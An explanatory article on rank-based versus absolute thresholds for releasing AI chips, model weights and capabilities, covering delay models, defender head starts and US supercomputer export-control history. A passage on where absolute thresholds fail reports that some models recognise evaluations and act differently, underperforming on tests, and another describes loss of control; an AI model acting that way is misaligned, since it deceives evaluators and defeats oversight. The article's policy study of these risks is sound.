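# Rank-Based and Absolute Thresholds for Releasing AI Chips, Model Weights and Capabilities

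## Release by rank and release by fixed threshold

Governments decide which AI chips companies may export, and AI companies decide which of their models the public may download or use. Some of the rules they follow or propose depend on rank. Such a rule might allow the release of any model two generations behind the best one, on the view that older technology is safe to share. Other rules set a fixed threshold. A company might withhold any model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

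The two-generations rule is a rank-based threshold, which ties release to how far a technology is behind a moving reference point, such as the best current model or chip. The biological-weapon rule is an absolute threshold, which ties release to a fixed level of capability, performance or risk, whatever others have. The moving reference point is usually the frontier, the most capable technology at a given time. Most published comparisons use the frontier of released models, because outsiders cannot test the stronger models that developers keep private.

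The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose this year's best model is the first that could guide a novice to a working pathogen. Under the two-generations rule, its developer may publish it once two better generations exist, even though its instructions would work as well as before. Under the absolute rule, the developer must withhold it for as long as the danger lasts. If instead no existing model is dangerous, the absolute rule allows developers to release all of them immediately, while the rank-based rule still holds back the best ones with no gain in safety.

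An absolute threshold need not refer to a weapon. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts thresholds by what they measure. A capability threshold is set at a particular ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of harm. Aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable accident record from which to estimate such a probability. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act, for example, places heavier duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put that year's frontier at 10^25 to 10^26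 operations, so the EU's threshold was then at the lower edge of the frontier. As training runs grow, a model at that fixed threshold ranks further and further behind the best models.

Many AI developers set capability thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in every policy it covered, including thresholds for help with biological weapons. A developer can usually still offer customers a model that crosses a threshold, but must first protect it against theft and misuse.

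Rank-based and absolute thresholds also require different tests. A rank-based threshold only requires comparing two models, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* estimates that automated benchmarks can do this within days. For an absolute threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, testers have to find out what a person could do with the model. They might check whether it supplies a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Or they might have novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and compare success rates, which takes far more money and effort.

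Cheap benchmarks can sometimes replace expensive safety evaluations. If evaluators have already judged one model safe to release, and a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the new one is probably safe too. A rank-based threshold, such as allowing the release of models two generations behind the best, also relies on one model being weaker than another, but it doesn't require anyone to have shown that the stronger model is safe.

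### Chips, weights and access

The harm from a mistaken release depends on what was released. A government that regrets allowing a sale of AI chips can refuse the next licence, but it has no practical way to recover the chips from a foreign data centre, where they may keep working for years.

Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the download does not include safety filters that run on the developer's servers.

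A closed model stays on those servers, and customers reach it through the developer's service. The developer can use staged access, starting with selected users and adding more later. It can also cut users off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred the American developer Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). All customers lost them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, while other Anthropic models stayed available.

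Even this kind of release is only partly reversible. A rival may already have trained its own model on the outputs (distillation), and an attacker may already have gotten the help he wanted. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats the ability to modify a deployment quickly as useful mainly against risks that grow gradually, and less so against sudden, severe harm. Published weights cannot be recalled, so an error in the threshold matters most for them.

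### Four ways to state distance

"Behind the frontier" has no meaning until someone picks a unit.

The simplest measure is place in a ranking, but this depends on how crowded the field is and doesn't show how far apart the entries are. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without two new American models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. In such a field, a Western model could drop several places in a month without becoming less capable. Counting generations is a coarse form of ranking with a further problem: a generation has no fixed length or size, and the seller decides when a new one begins.

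Distance in months is the lag between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses months to define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It compares this with the Frontier Model Forum's definition, under which a frontier model outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. The first definition counts time from when somebody reaches a level of performance, while the second counts from when a product goes into wide use.

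Points on a capability scale measure the size of the gap directly. The best-known scale is perhaps the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Points also do not convert into months at a constant rate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that feature. A ten-point gap therefore equals about nine months at the faster pace and twenty at the slower. A sudden jump at the top can also make a gap large in points but small in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only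 3.4 months behind by matching score, yet 9 points below the best closed model, which scored 60.

The last unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes how a regulator might use it. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would note the largest existing model, and any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute would fall under extra reporting duties. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

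Four invented models show how much the result can depend on the unit used. Suppose the frontier gains one point a month on a general capability scale. Model A came out this month, C four months ago, D eight months ago and B nine months ago. D is specialized for computer hacking.

| Model | Place on a hacking leaderboard | Months behind the frontier when it came out | Points behind the frontier today | Orders of magnitude less training compute than the frontier model |
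|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4th | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 9th | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 5th | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| D | 2nd | 12 | 20 | 3 |

Each model is the closest to the frontier on one measure. A regulator that releases models at least six months behind the frontier would hold back only B. Requiring a gap of at least ten points would hold back only A, requiring a gap of at least one order of magnitude would hold back only C, and requiring a rank outside the top three on the leaderboard would hold back only D. A regulator using any one of these rules could truthfully say that it releases nothing near the frontier.

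Model D is the worrying case because it is the furthest behind on three of the four measures but the best of the four models at hacking. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its field.

### Behind whom?

A distance also needs a reference point, which might be the leader's best product, the developer's own best, a rival's best, or the best that anyone can get freely. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, released in August 2025, was behind the first two. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, says that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

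Choosing between rank and a fixed threshold can change whether a chip is released. A chip company's four best products might score 100, 80, 60 and 40 for speed, while a foreign buyer's own industry can make nothing above 25. The chip that scores 40 is the seller's fourth best, which is how US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described Nvidia's H20 in 2025. It is 60 percent slower than the seller's top product but 60 percent faster than the best chip the buyer can make. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose of the export rule.

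A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 uses rank to decide how much scrutiny a model gets and an absolute threshold to decide the hardest cases. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that trails on average may still lead in one of them. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek may publish weights that fall below the open-weight reference, while models that match or exceed it need further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in some area, DeepSeek may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below fixed "red lines".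 It is unclear how firmly DeepSeek stands behind the policy, because the Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had gone from the company's website a day later.

### Marginal risk

Comparing a release with the best freely available model is a way of judging marginal risk rather than total risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

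The argument for release is that publishing a model adds little risk if anyone can already download a stronger one that gives the same dangerous help. This is reasonable, but only if the baseline is a model that dangerous users can already use for that help. The best closed model often is not, because its developer may block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone stopped by these safeguards would gain a good deal from a somewhat weaker open-weight model without them. A model well behind the frontier can therefore still carry a high marginal risk.

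Williams and colleagues worry that small increases in risk will add up to a large one, as each company accepts slightly more risk than its competitors already have. They remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Keeping a lead and preventing a harm

Release rules serve two aims that people often conflate in public debate. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that limits on open weights might make biological weapons harder to design and acquire, and might also stop "countries of concern" from building on American models to gain an advantage in AI research.

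A country's lead over a rival is relative, so rank is the natural way to measure it. Selling the rival an old chip does little to reduce that lead if the rival can already make something better. Otherwise, the sale reduces the lead, however old the chip is. A rank-based threshold can account for this if it compares the chip with what the rival has rather than with the seller's other products.

The risk of a specific harm depends on what a person can do with the technology. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. Its rank affects the danger only indirectly. For instance, once stronger models exist, the same help may already be freely available elsewhere, or defenders may have had time to use those models to prepare.

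The same finding can therefore be enough for one aim but not the other. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. That figure is close to what someone trying to preserve a lead needs to know. Someone trying to prevent attacks on hospitals can use it to estimate roughly when today's closed capabilities will be free to download, but would still need to test whether those capabilities are enough for such an attack.

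The wish to keep a lead can also favour release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues for more American releases because developers around the world now build on Chinese open-weight models by default. To compete with China, it proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation to guard against specific harms.

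## When being behind the frontier makes a release safer: theoretical models

A rank-based threshold delays releases. Whether it also makes them safer depends on what happens during the delay, and simple arithmetic shows the conditions under which it does.

Suppose a single scale measures one dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. A model above a certain point on the scale, the danger level, gives the capability to any attacker who can download it. The frontier, meaning the best publicly released model, starts d points below the danger level and gains g points a month, so it reaches that level after d/g months. If this best model is closed and its developer's safeguards work, attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of the same strength.

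If a rule lets developers publish weights L months behind the frontier, the best published model always matches the frontier of L months ago, so it crosses the danger level at month d/g + L. As long as the frontier keeps improving, the rule delays the dangerous release by exactly L months but doesn't prevent it, because it sets no fixed limit on the capability of released models.

### Two generations behind, in numbers

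Suppose the frontier is 12 points below the danger level and gains 2 points a month. A new generation comes out every six months, and the rule allows the release of anything two generations behind. The frontier crosses the danger level at month 6, and a published model, twelve months behind, crosses it at month 18.

The twelve months help only if defenders use them to prepare. Suppose governments, hospitals and software companies start work on their defences when the frontier crosses the threshold, need 18 months, and finish at month 24. That leaves six months of exposure, when attackers have the capability and the defences aren't ready. In general, exposure is the time defenders need minus L, or zero if L is longer.

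If growth doubles to 4 points a month and the length of a generation halves to three months, the frontier crosses at month 3 and the published model at month 9. Defenders finish at month 21, so exposure lasts 12 months, twice as long as before, although the wording of the rule is the same.

A regulator tracking the gap in points or generations would see no change, even though defenders had lost half their time. A generation adds 12 points in both cases (six months at 2 points a month, or three months at 4), so the published model is always 24 points behind. A "twelve months behind" rule would do better because, in the faster case, it would delay the release until month 15 and keep exposure at six months.

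This result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders always need 18 months. If faster AI progress also halved that time to nine months, they would finish at month 12 and exposure would fall to three months. Such a speedup is plausible for fixing software bugs, where AI can do much of the work, but less plausible for building vaccine factories or replacing old hospital equipment.

### A rival with an open model

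Now suppose that every developer follows the rule except one, which publishes open-weight models only four months behind the frontier. This lag is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

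| Case | Frontier crosses | Attackers get the capability | Defences ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress, everyone follows the rule | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Faster progress, everyone follows the rule | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 21 | 12 months |
| Slower progress, rival four months behind | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 24 | 14 months |
| Faster progress, rival four months behind | Month 3 | Month 7 | Month 21 | 14 months |

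When the model includes the rival, exposure lasts 14 months whether the rule requires two generations or ten, because the shortest lag determines when attackers gain the capability, and that lag is the rival's. A stricter rule would only further delay users' access to the other developers' models.

This assumes that the rival is four months behind in the dangerous capability itself. A developer four months behind on general benchmarks might be fifteen months behind in biology, and then the twelve-month rule would again determine the date.

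### Why followers catch up

Even if nobody published weights, other developers would eventually reach the danger level on their own. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with a model of training costs. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell partly because better chips doubled the computation available per dollar about every two years. Algorithms improved faster, halving the computation needed for that accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

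In the model, money buys computation and algorithms turn computation into performance. Both steps become more efficient over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, even for the biggest spenders.

In the ImageNet example, the cost fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, halving roughly every six months. At that pace, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present result in about 21 months, and one with a hundredth of it in about three and a half years. The leader would also have advanced by then, so the developers' ranking could stay the same for years while all of them gained one capability after another.

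Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, and Pilz and colleagues discuss what changes when the assumptions don't hold.

- Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, so the leader's advantage grows.
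- Leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, which also widens the gap.
- A developer can publish its weights, or a thief can steal them. Either lets others skip the cost of training, and the lag for that model drops to almost nothing.

They also consider what happens when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. The leader then has little to gain from cheaper computation, while followers still gain a lot and catch up. A ceiling would undermine a rule that measures how far a model is behind the frontier in months. If the frontier stopped improving above the danger level, then one year later a model "twelve months behind" would be exactly as capable as the frontier.

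### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the same falling costs and asks how to use the time before a capability spreads. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it. In the worked example, the buffer is the twelve months from month 6 to month 18.

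Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in her argument against proposals to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. A policy with a frontier target covers whatever is most advanced at the time, which takes enormous computing clusters that a government can find and watch. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. This second kind of policy gets harder to enforce every year, because a task that once took a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip just a couple of years later.

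She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that real nuclear controls have already required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they are somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

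Toner therefore wants society to use the buffer to prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning for recovery. For pathogens, she suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent, and observe that restricting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

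A buffer can be lengthened by delaying wide availability or by forecasting the capability. Toner favours modest delays, including the existing habit of keeping the newest models closed. As for forecasting, suppose evaluators in the slower case could warn defenders six months before the frontier crosses the danger level. Defenders would start at month 0 and finish at month 18, just as the published model crosses, so there would be no exposure. Even with the rival, where a release rule is no longer effective, the same warning would cut exposure from 14 months to eight.

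The argument assumes that someone notices the capability early, that defenders act on the news, and that a workable defence exists. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the slower case, a technique that got 8 more points out of downloaded models would move the attackers' date from month 18 to month 14 and lengthen exposure from six months to ten.

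Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare for cyberattacks. It also reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Half a year later, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described an "onslaught" of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had named Black October. Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. This is some evidence that defenders use the time they have and need a lot of it.

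### Competition between states and companies

Rank is a suitable measure for contests where the outcome depends on being ahead of a rival, and even a small lead can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster system can take profits that slower ones miss.

Military competition between great powers is partly like this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for deep repression. He says that whether those models have open weights is irrelevant to this concern, which is about a change in the countries' ranking.

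Toner also finds chip controls most promising here. They are much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips needed to train a frontier model than for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, where they are useless.

But an inferior technology can still be good enough to change a war. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) discusses the cheap drones that helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger and better-equipped opponent. They gave Ukraine reconnaissance and precision strikes without the budget of a great power, though the advantage shrank as both sides adopted them. A government that judged such a drone only by its distance from the best military aircraft would have badly underestimated it. For military uses, governments that apply a rank-based rule therefore also need to assess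 what the older product can already do.

### Cyber defence with a stronger model

Among specific harms, the case for a rank-based threshold is strongest for cyberattacks, because a defender with the stronger model may find and fix a flaw before the attacker finds it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw.

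An AI laboratory moves first. It can release its new model to both sides at once, to neither, or to the defender some weeks early.

When the attacker and defender always have the same model, progress doesn't help the defender much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, on a scale where one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw lowers welfare by 1 point. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

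The average waiting times implied by their success rates show why. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker has a working exploit after about seven weeks and the defender ships a patch after about ten. With Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly twelve weeks, so on average the patch comes out first. In the game, users then take another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere, and better AI doesn't speed this up.

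Landolt and colleagues calculate that the laboratory should give defenders a head start of 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix, and 12 weeks if there is one. These numbers deserve little weight, because the success rates behind them were estimated from benchmark results by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The game also has at most three flaws, and the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders cannot. The conclusion that some head start is better than none is more reliable. It held in 80 to 95 percent of trials when they varied the estimates at random, depending on which pair of models they compared.

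A rank-based rule for open weights can produce this kind of gap, but only if defenders use the newer closed model. If the laboratory withholds that model from everybody, both sides stay on the old one and the defender gains no advantage. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, notes that the roughly six-month lag of open models could give defenders a window, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A large software company may get early access while a regional hospital does not.

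Commey's model adds attackers who have other routes to the capability. They might steal the weights, train on a closed model's outputs, or use a comparable foreign model. A head start then works only if defenders deploy their protection before the public release and also before the attackers find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

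μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, the chance drops to 11 percent, and even an endless head start would barely improve it. The length of a lag in months is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with both speeds.

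In the same model, a lag affects some groups more than others. At Commey's illustrative rates, about 61 percent of sophisticated attackers have a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with about 50 percent of ordinary defenders. Withholding an AI model could therefore hold back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Casual attackers, however, have few other routes to the capability, so a lag stops nearly all of them for as long as it lasts.

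### Pathogens and loss of control

The case for rank-based thresholds is much weaker where a stronger model can't undo what a weaker one makes possible. Pilz and colleagues suspect this is true of biology. If someone used one protein-prediction model to design a toxic substance, they write, a better model might still struggle to come up with a cure. Any cure it found would also have to go through trials, manufacture and delivery.

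In the delay model, this means that defenders need a very long time, or that no adequate defence exists. If defences against a pathogen take ten years, a twelve-month lag reduces exposure from ten years to nine. Toner accepts that frontier models could sometimes help develop vaccines against engineered viruses, but she treats this as one use of the buffer, alongside measures such as DNA screening that don't depend on having the better model.

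Biology also has specialized models that rank low on a general scale. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train. That is about a thousandth of what OpenAI used in the same year to train GPT-3, a general language model that was no use for such work. A rule that allowed models to be released according to their distance from the largest training run would have permitted the immediate release of a tool like AlphaFold. AlphaFold itself mainly benefits science, but a similar tool for predicting how viruses infect their hosts could help someone make a weapon.

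Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own goals and people can't stop it. A more advanced system may not help against this danger because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, models that are hard to control are also hard to use for defence. A leading company might recognize the problem and refuse to deploy its model, but cheaper computation would still spread the ability to build a similar one. The company's lead could even shrink, because a careful leader may slow down while others don't.

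Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because, she reasons, people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. A lag might still help if researchers used it to learn how to control models at the capability level in question. This buffer for safety research would have to last as long as the research takes, and nobody knows how long that is.

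### Where absolute thresholds fail

An absolute threshold avoids the basic defect of the rank-based rule. In the slower case, a developer with a perfect test publishes its models until month 6 and then publishes nothing stronger. If every developer does the same, attackers never get the capability from published weights.

If the test underestimates capability by 6 points, the developer keeps publishing its newest models until month 9. Because this threshold requires no lag, attackers get a dangerous model at month 6, as soon as one exists. Defenders finish at month 24, so exposure lasts 18 months, three times as long as under the two-generations rule. A developer that required both a passed test and a twelve-month lag would have had until month 18 to discover the mistake, and could have learned from a year of customers' experience.

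Such errors are a realistic possibility. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the international report of the same name, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response. A model that does worse when it recognizes a test could pass a threshold it should fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names this awareness as a limitation of the company's assessment of misaligned models, along with the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. Sudden changes are a particular problem for thresholds because the last model that passed may give no sign that the next one is far above the limit.

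The right threshold can also change over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people have access, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Once defenders in the worked example finish their work at month 24, a model at the old danger level may no longer be dangerous, and keeping the old threshold would block its release for no good reason. But a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to revise a threshold for convenience. Before its August 2026 report, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

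Finally, an absolute threshold becomes less effective once somebody else has released the capability. If the rival is four months behind, attackers have what they need at month 10, even if everyone else observes the threshold. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) made this argument in June about the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos, saying that freely available models had closed the gap. Epoch AI's four-month average suggests that the gap had not fully closed, but a few months is a short time to keep a capability from attackers.

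Whether the threshold has become pointless depends on which attackers it was meant to stop. Commey argues that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not change that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can still stop casual attackers who have no usable substitute.

Commey therefore calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if attackers have a substitute for only one of them, or if defenders could quickly use only one. To test how much these differences matter, he compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best in some combinations. Controlled access was best in 2.5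 percent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of the combinations where they were slowest and in 12.9 percent of those where they were fastest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of assumptions Commey allows.

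## Earlier export rules that moved with the leading edge

Governments revise their rules as technology improves, as two export controls illustrate, although rules stay fixed in theoretical models. From the Cold War into the 2000s, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers and repeatedly raised the performance limit as computers got faster. Taiwan restricts which chipmaking processes TSMC, its largest company, may use in factories abroad, based on how far each process is behind the best one in Taiwan.

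### From a list of machines to a number

Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed the US government's approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) attributes the change to personal computers. Manufacturers around the world were making millions of these small machines, and officials had no practical way to track them, so in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first wave.

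In 1984 the United States made an agreement with Japan, its main competitor, to control exports of the largest computers. For its first seven years, the agreement covered a list of the ten or so fastest computers, which is close to a pure rank-based threshold. But a new computer came under the controls whenever it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second, and this fixed number became outdated as computers improved. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) forecast that desktop computers would pass it that year. Officials would then have had to police tens of thousands of sites, up from a few hundred.

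The panel wanted the government to consider a relative threshold that would cover only the most powerful n percent of computers. It also proposed that, unless an agency objected, controls on most computer products expire after ten years for products costing $1 million or more and after two years for those costing $4,000 or less.

In 1991 the government instead agreed with Japan on a new fixed threshold of 195 MTOPS, and from then on it made a separate decision each time it raised the threshold.

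MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware, mainly from how many operations its processors could perform each second and how many bits they handled at a time. (The current US rules for AI chips also combine speed with bit length.) This simple measure let officials compare a home computer and a supercomputer on one scale without running a program, but it did not account for software or the connections between separate computers, which later mattered a great deal.

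### The two-bound method

In 1995 the US government wanted a better basis for choosing the threshold and paid for the study by Goodman and colleagues. They started from three premises: some important military problems need very fast computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and fast computers have features that make it possible to control them. The policy has no purpose if either of the first two is false, and it can't work if the third is false.

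From these premises they derived two limits on any sensible threshold.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get despite the controls, whether that is a Western machine too common to track or one from the country's own industry. Unlike desktop computers sold through many dealers, traditional supercomputers were easy to control because they were bulky, were made in small numbers and needed the manufacturer's support for years. Goodman and colleagues also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature.

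The dangerous applications set the upper bound on the threshold. Goodman and colleagues asked people who worked on these applications what the smallest computer they could use was. The answer often depended on time, since a program that takes a month to break a code is no use to someone who needs the message within 24 hours. They then looked for the least demanding applications that still needed a more powerful computer than the uncontrollable ones. A threshold above that level would allow the export of computers that could run those applications.

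A threshold makes sense only while the lower bound is below the upper one. In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of military research applications began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The government could therefore set a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000.

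They didn't expect the range to last. They forecast that the lower bound would rise above the first group of applications, to about 7,500, by late 1996 or 1997, and above the second group, past 16,000, before the end of the decade. After that, only more demanding applications could justify a control. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

The method uses both kinds of threshold. The lower bound works like a rank-based threshold because it moves with the performance of the best computer that anyone can get. The upper bound is absolute, though it tends to fall over time as better algorithms let smaller machines do the same work.

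### Seven increases in eight years

The US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported in 1998 that the Clinton administration had relied on the study when it next raised the threshold. The administration chose 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the usable range, for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, and five more increases followed.

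| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Promote exports and update a limit that ordinary workstations had begun to exceed |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Controls below this level would become ineffectual |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Computers at the old level were too widely available to control |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Computers kept improving |
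| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | More powerful machines would soon be common, other countries would sell them, and buyers could link small computers together |

The 1994 figure was the level at which a computer counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. The later figures were the levels above which civilian buyers in Russia, China and similar countries needed a licence.

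From 1996 to 2002 the threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. It stayed fairly close to the forecast by Goodman and colleagues until early 2000, then rose more than ninefold over the next two years.

The usual argument for raising the threshold was foreign availability. If a Chinese laboratory can buy an equally fast computer from another country, blocking the American sale costs an American company money without keeping such a computer from the laboratory. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to computers, and it is hard to use in practice. In 1991 the National Academies' panel complained that decontrol came too late because officials wanted evidence that a controlled country was already using a product. Key terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no agreed definition, and each agency interpreted them to suit itself. By 2002 the government was acting on forecasts. According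 to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market early that year.

GAO objected to the reasoning behind several of the increases. In February 2000, it told Congress that it could not assess the 1999 levels because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The government had also never made clear which security interests the various levels protected, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of that testimony. A year later, after the rise to 85,000, Westin (2001), testifying for GAO in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee that the justification was inadequate and that the subject needed a comprehensive study.

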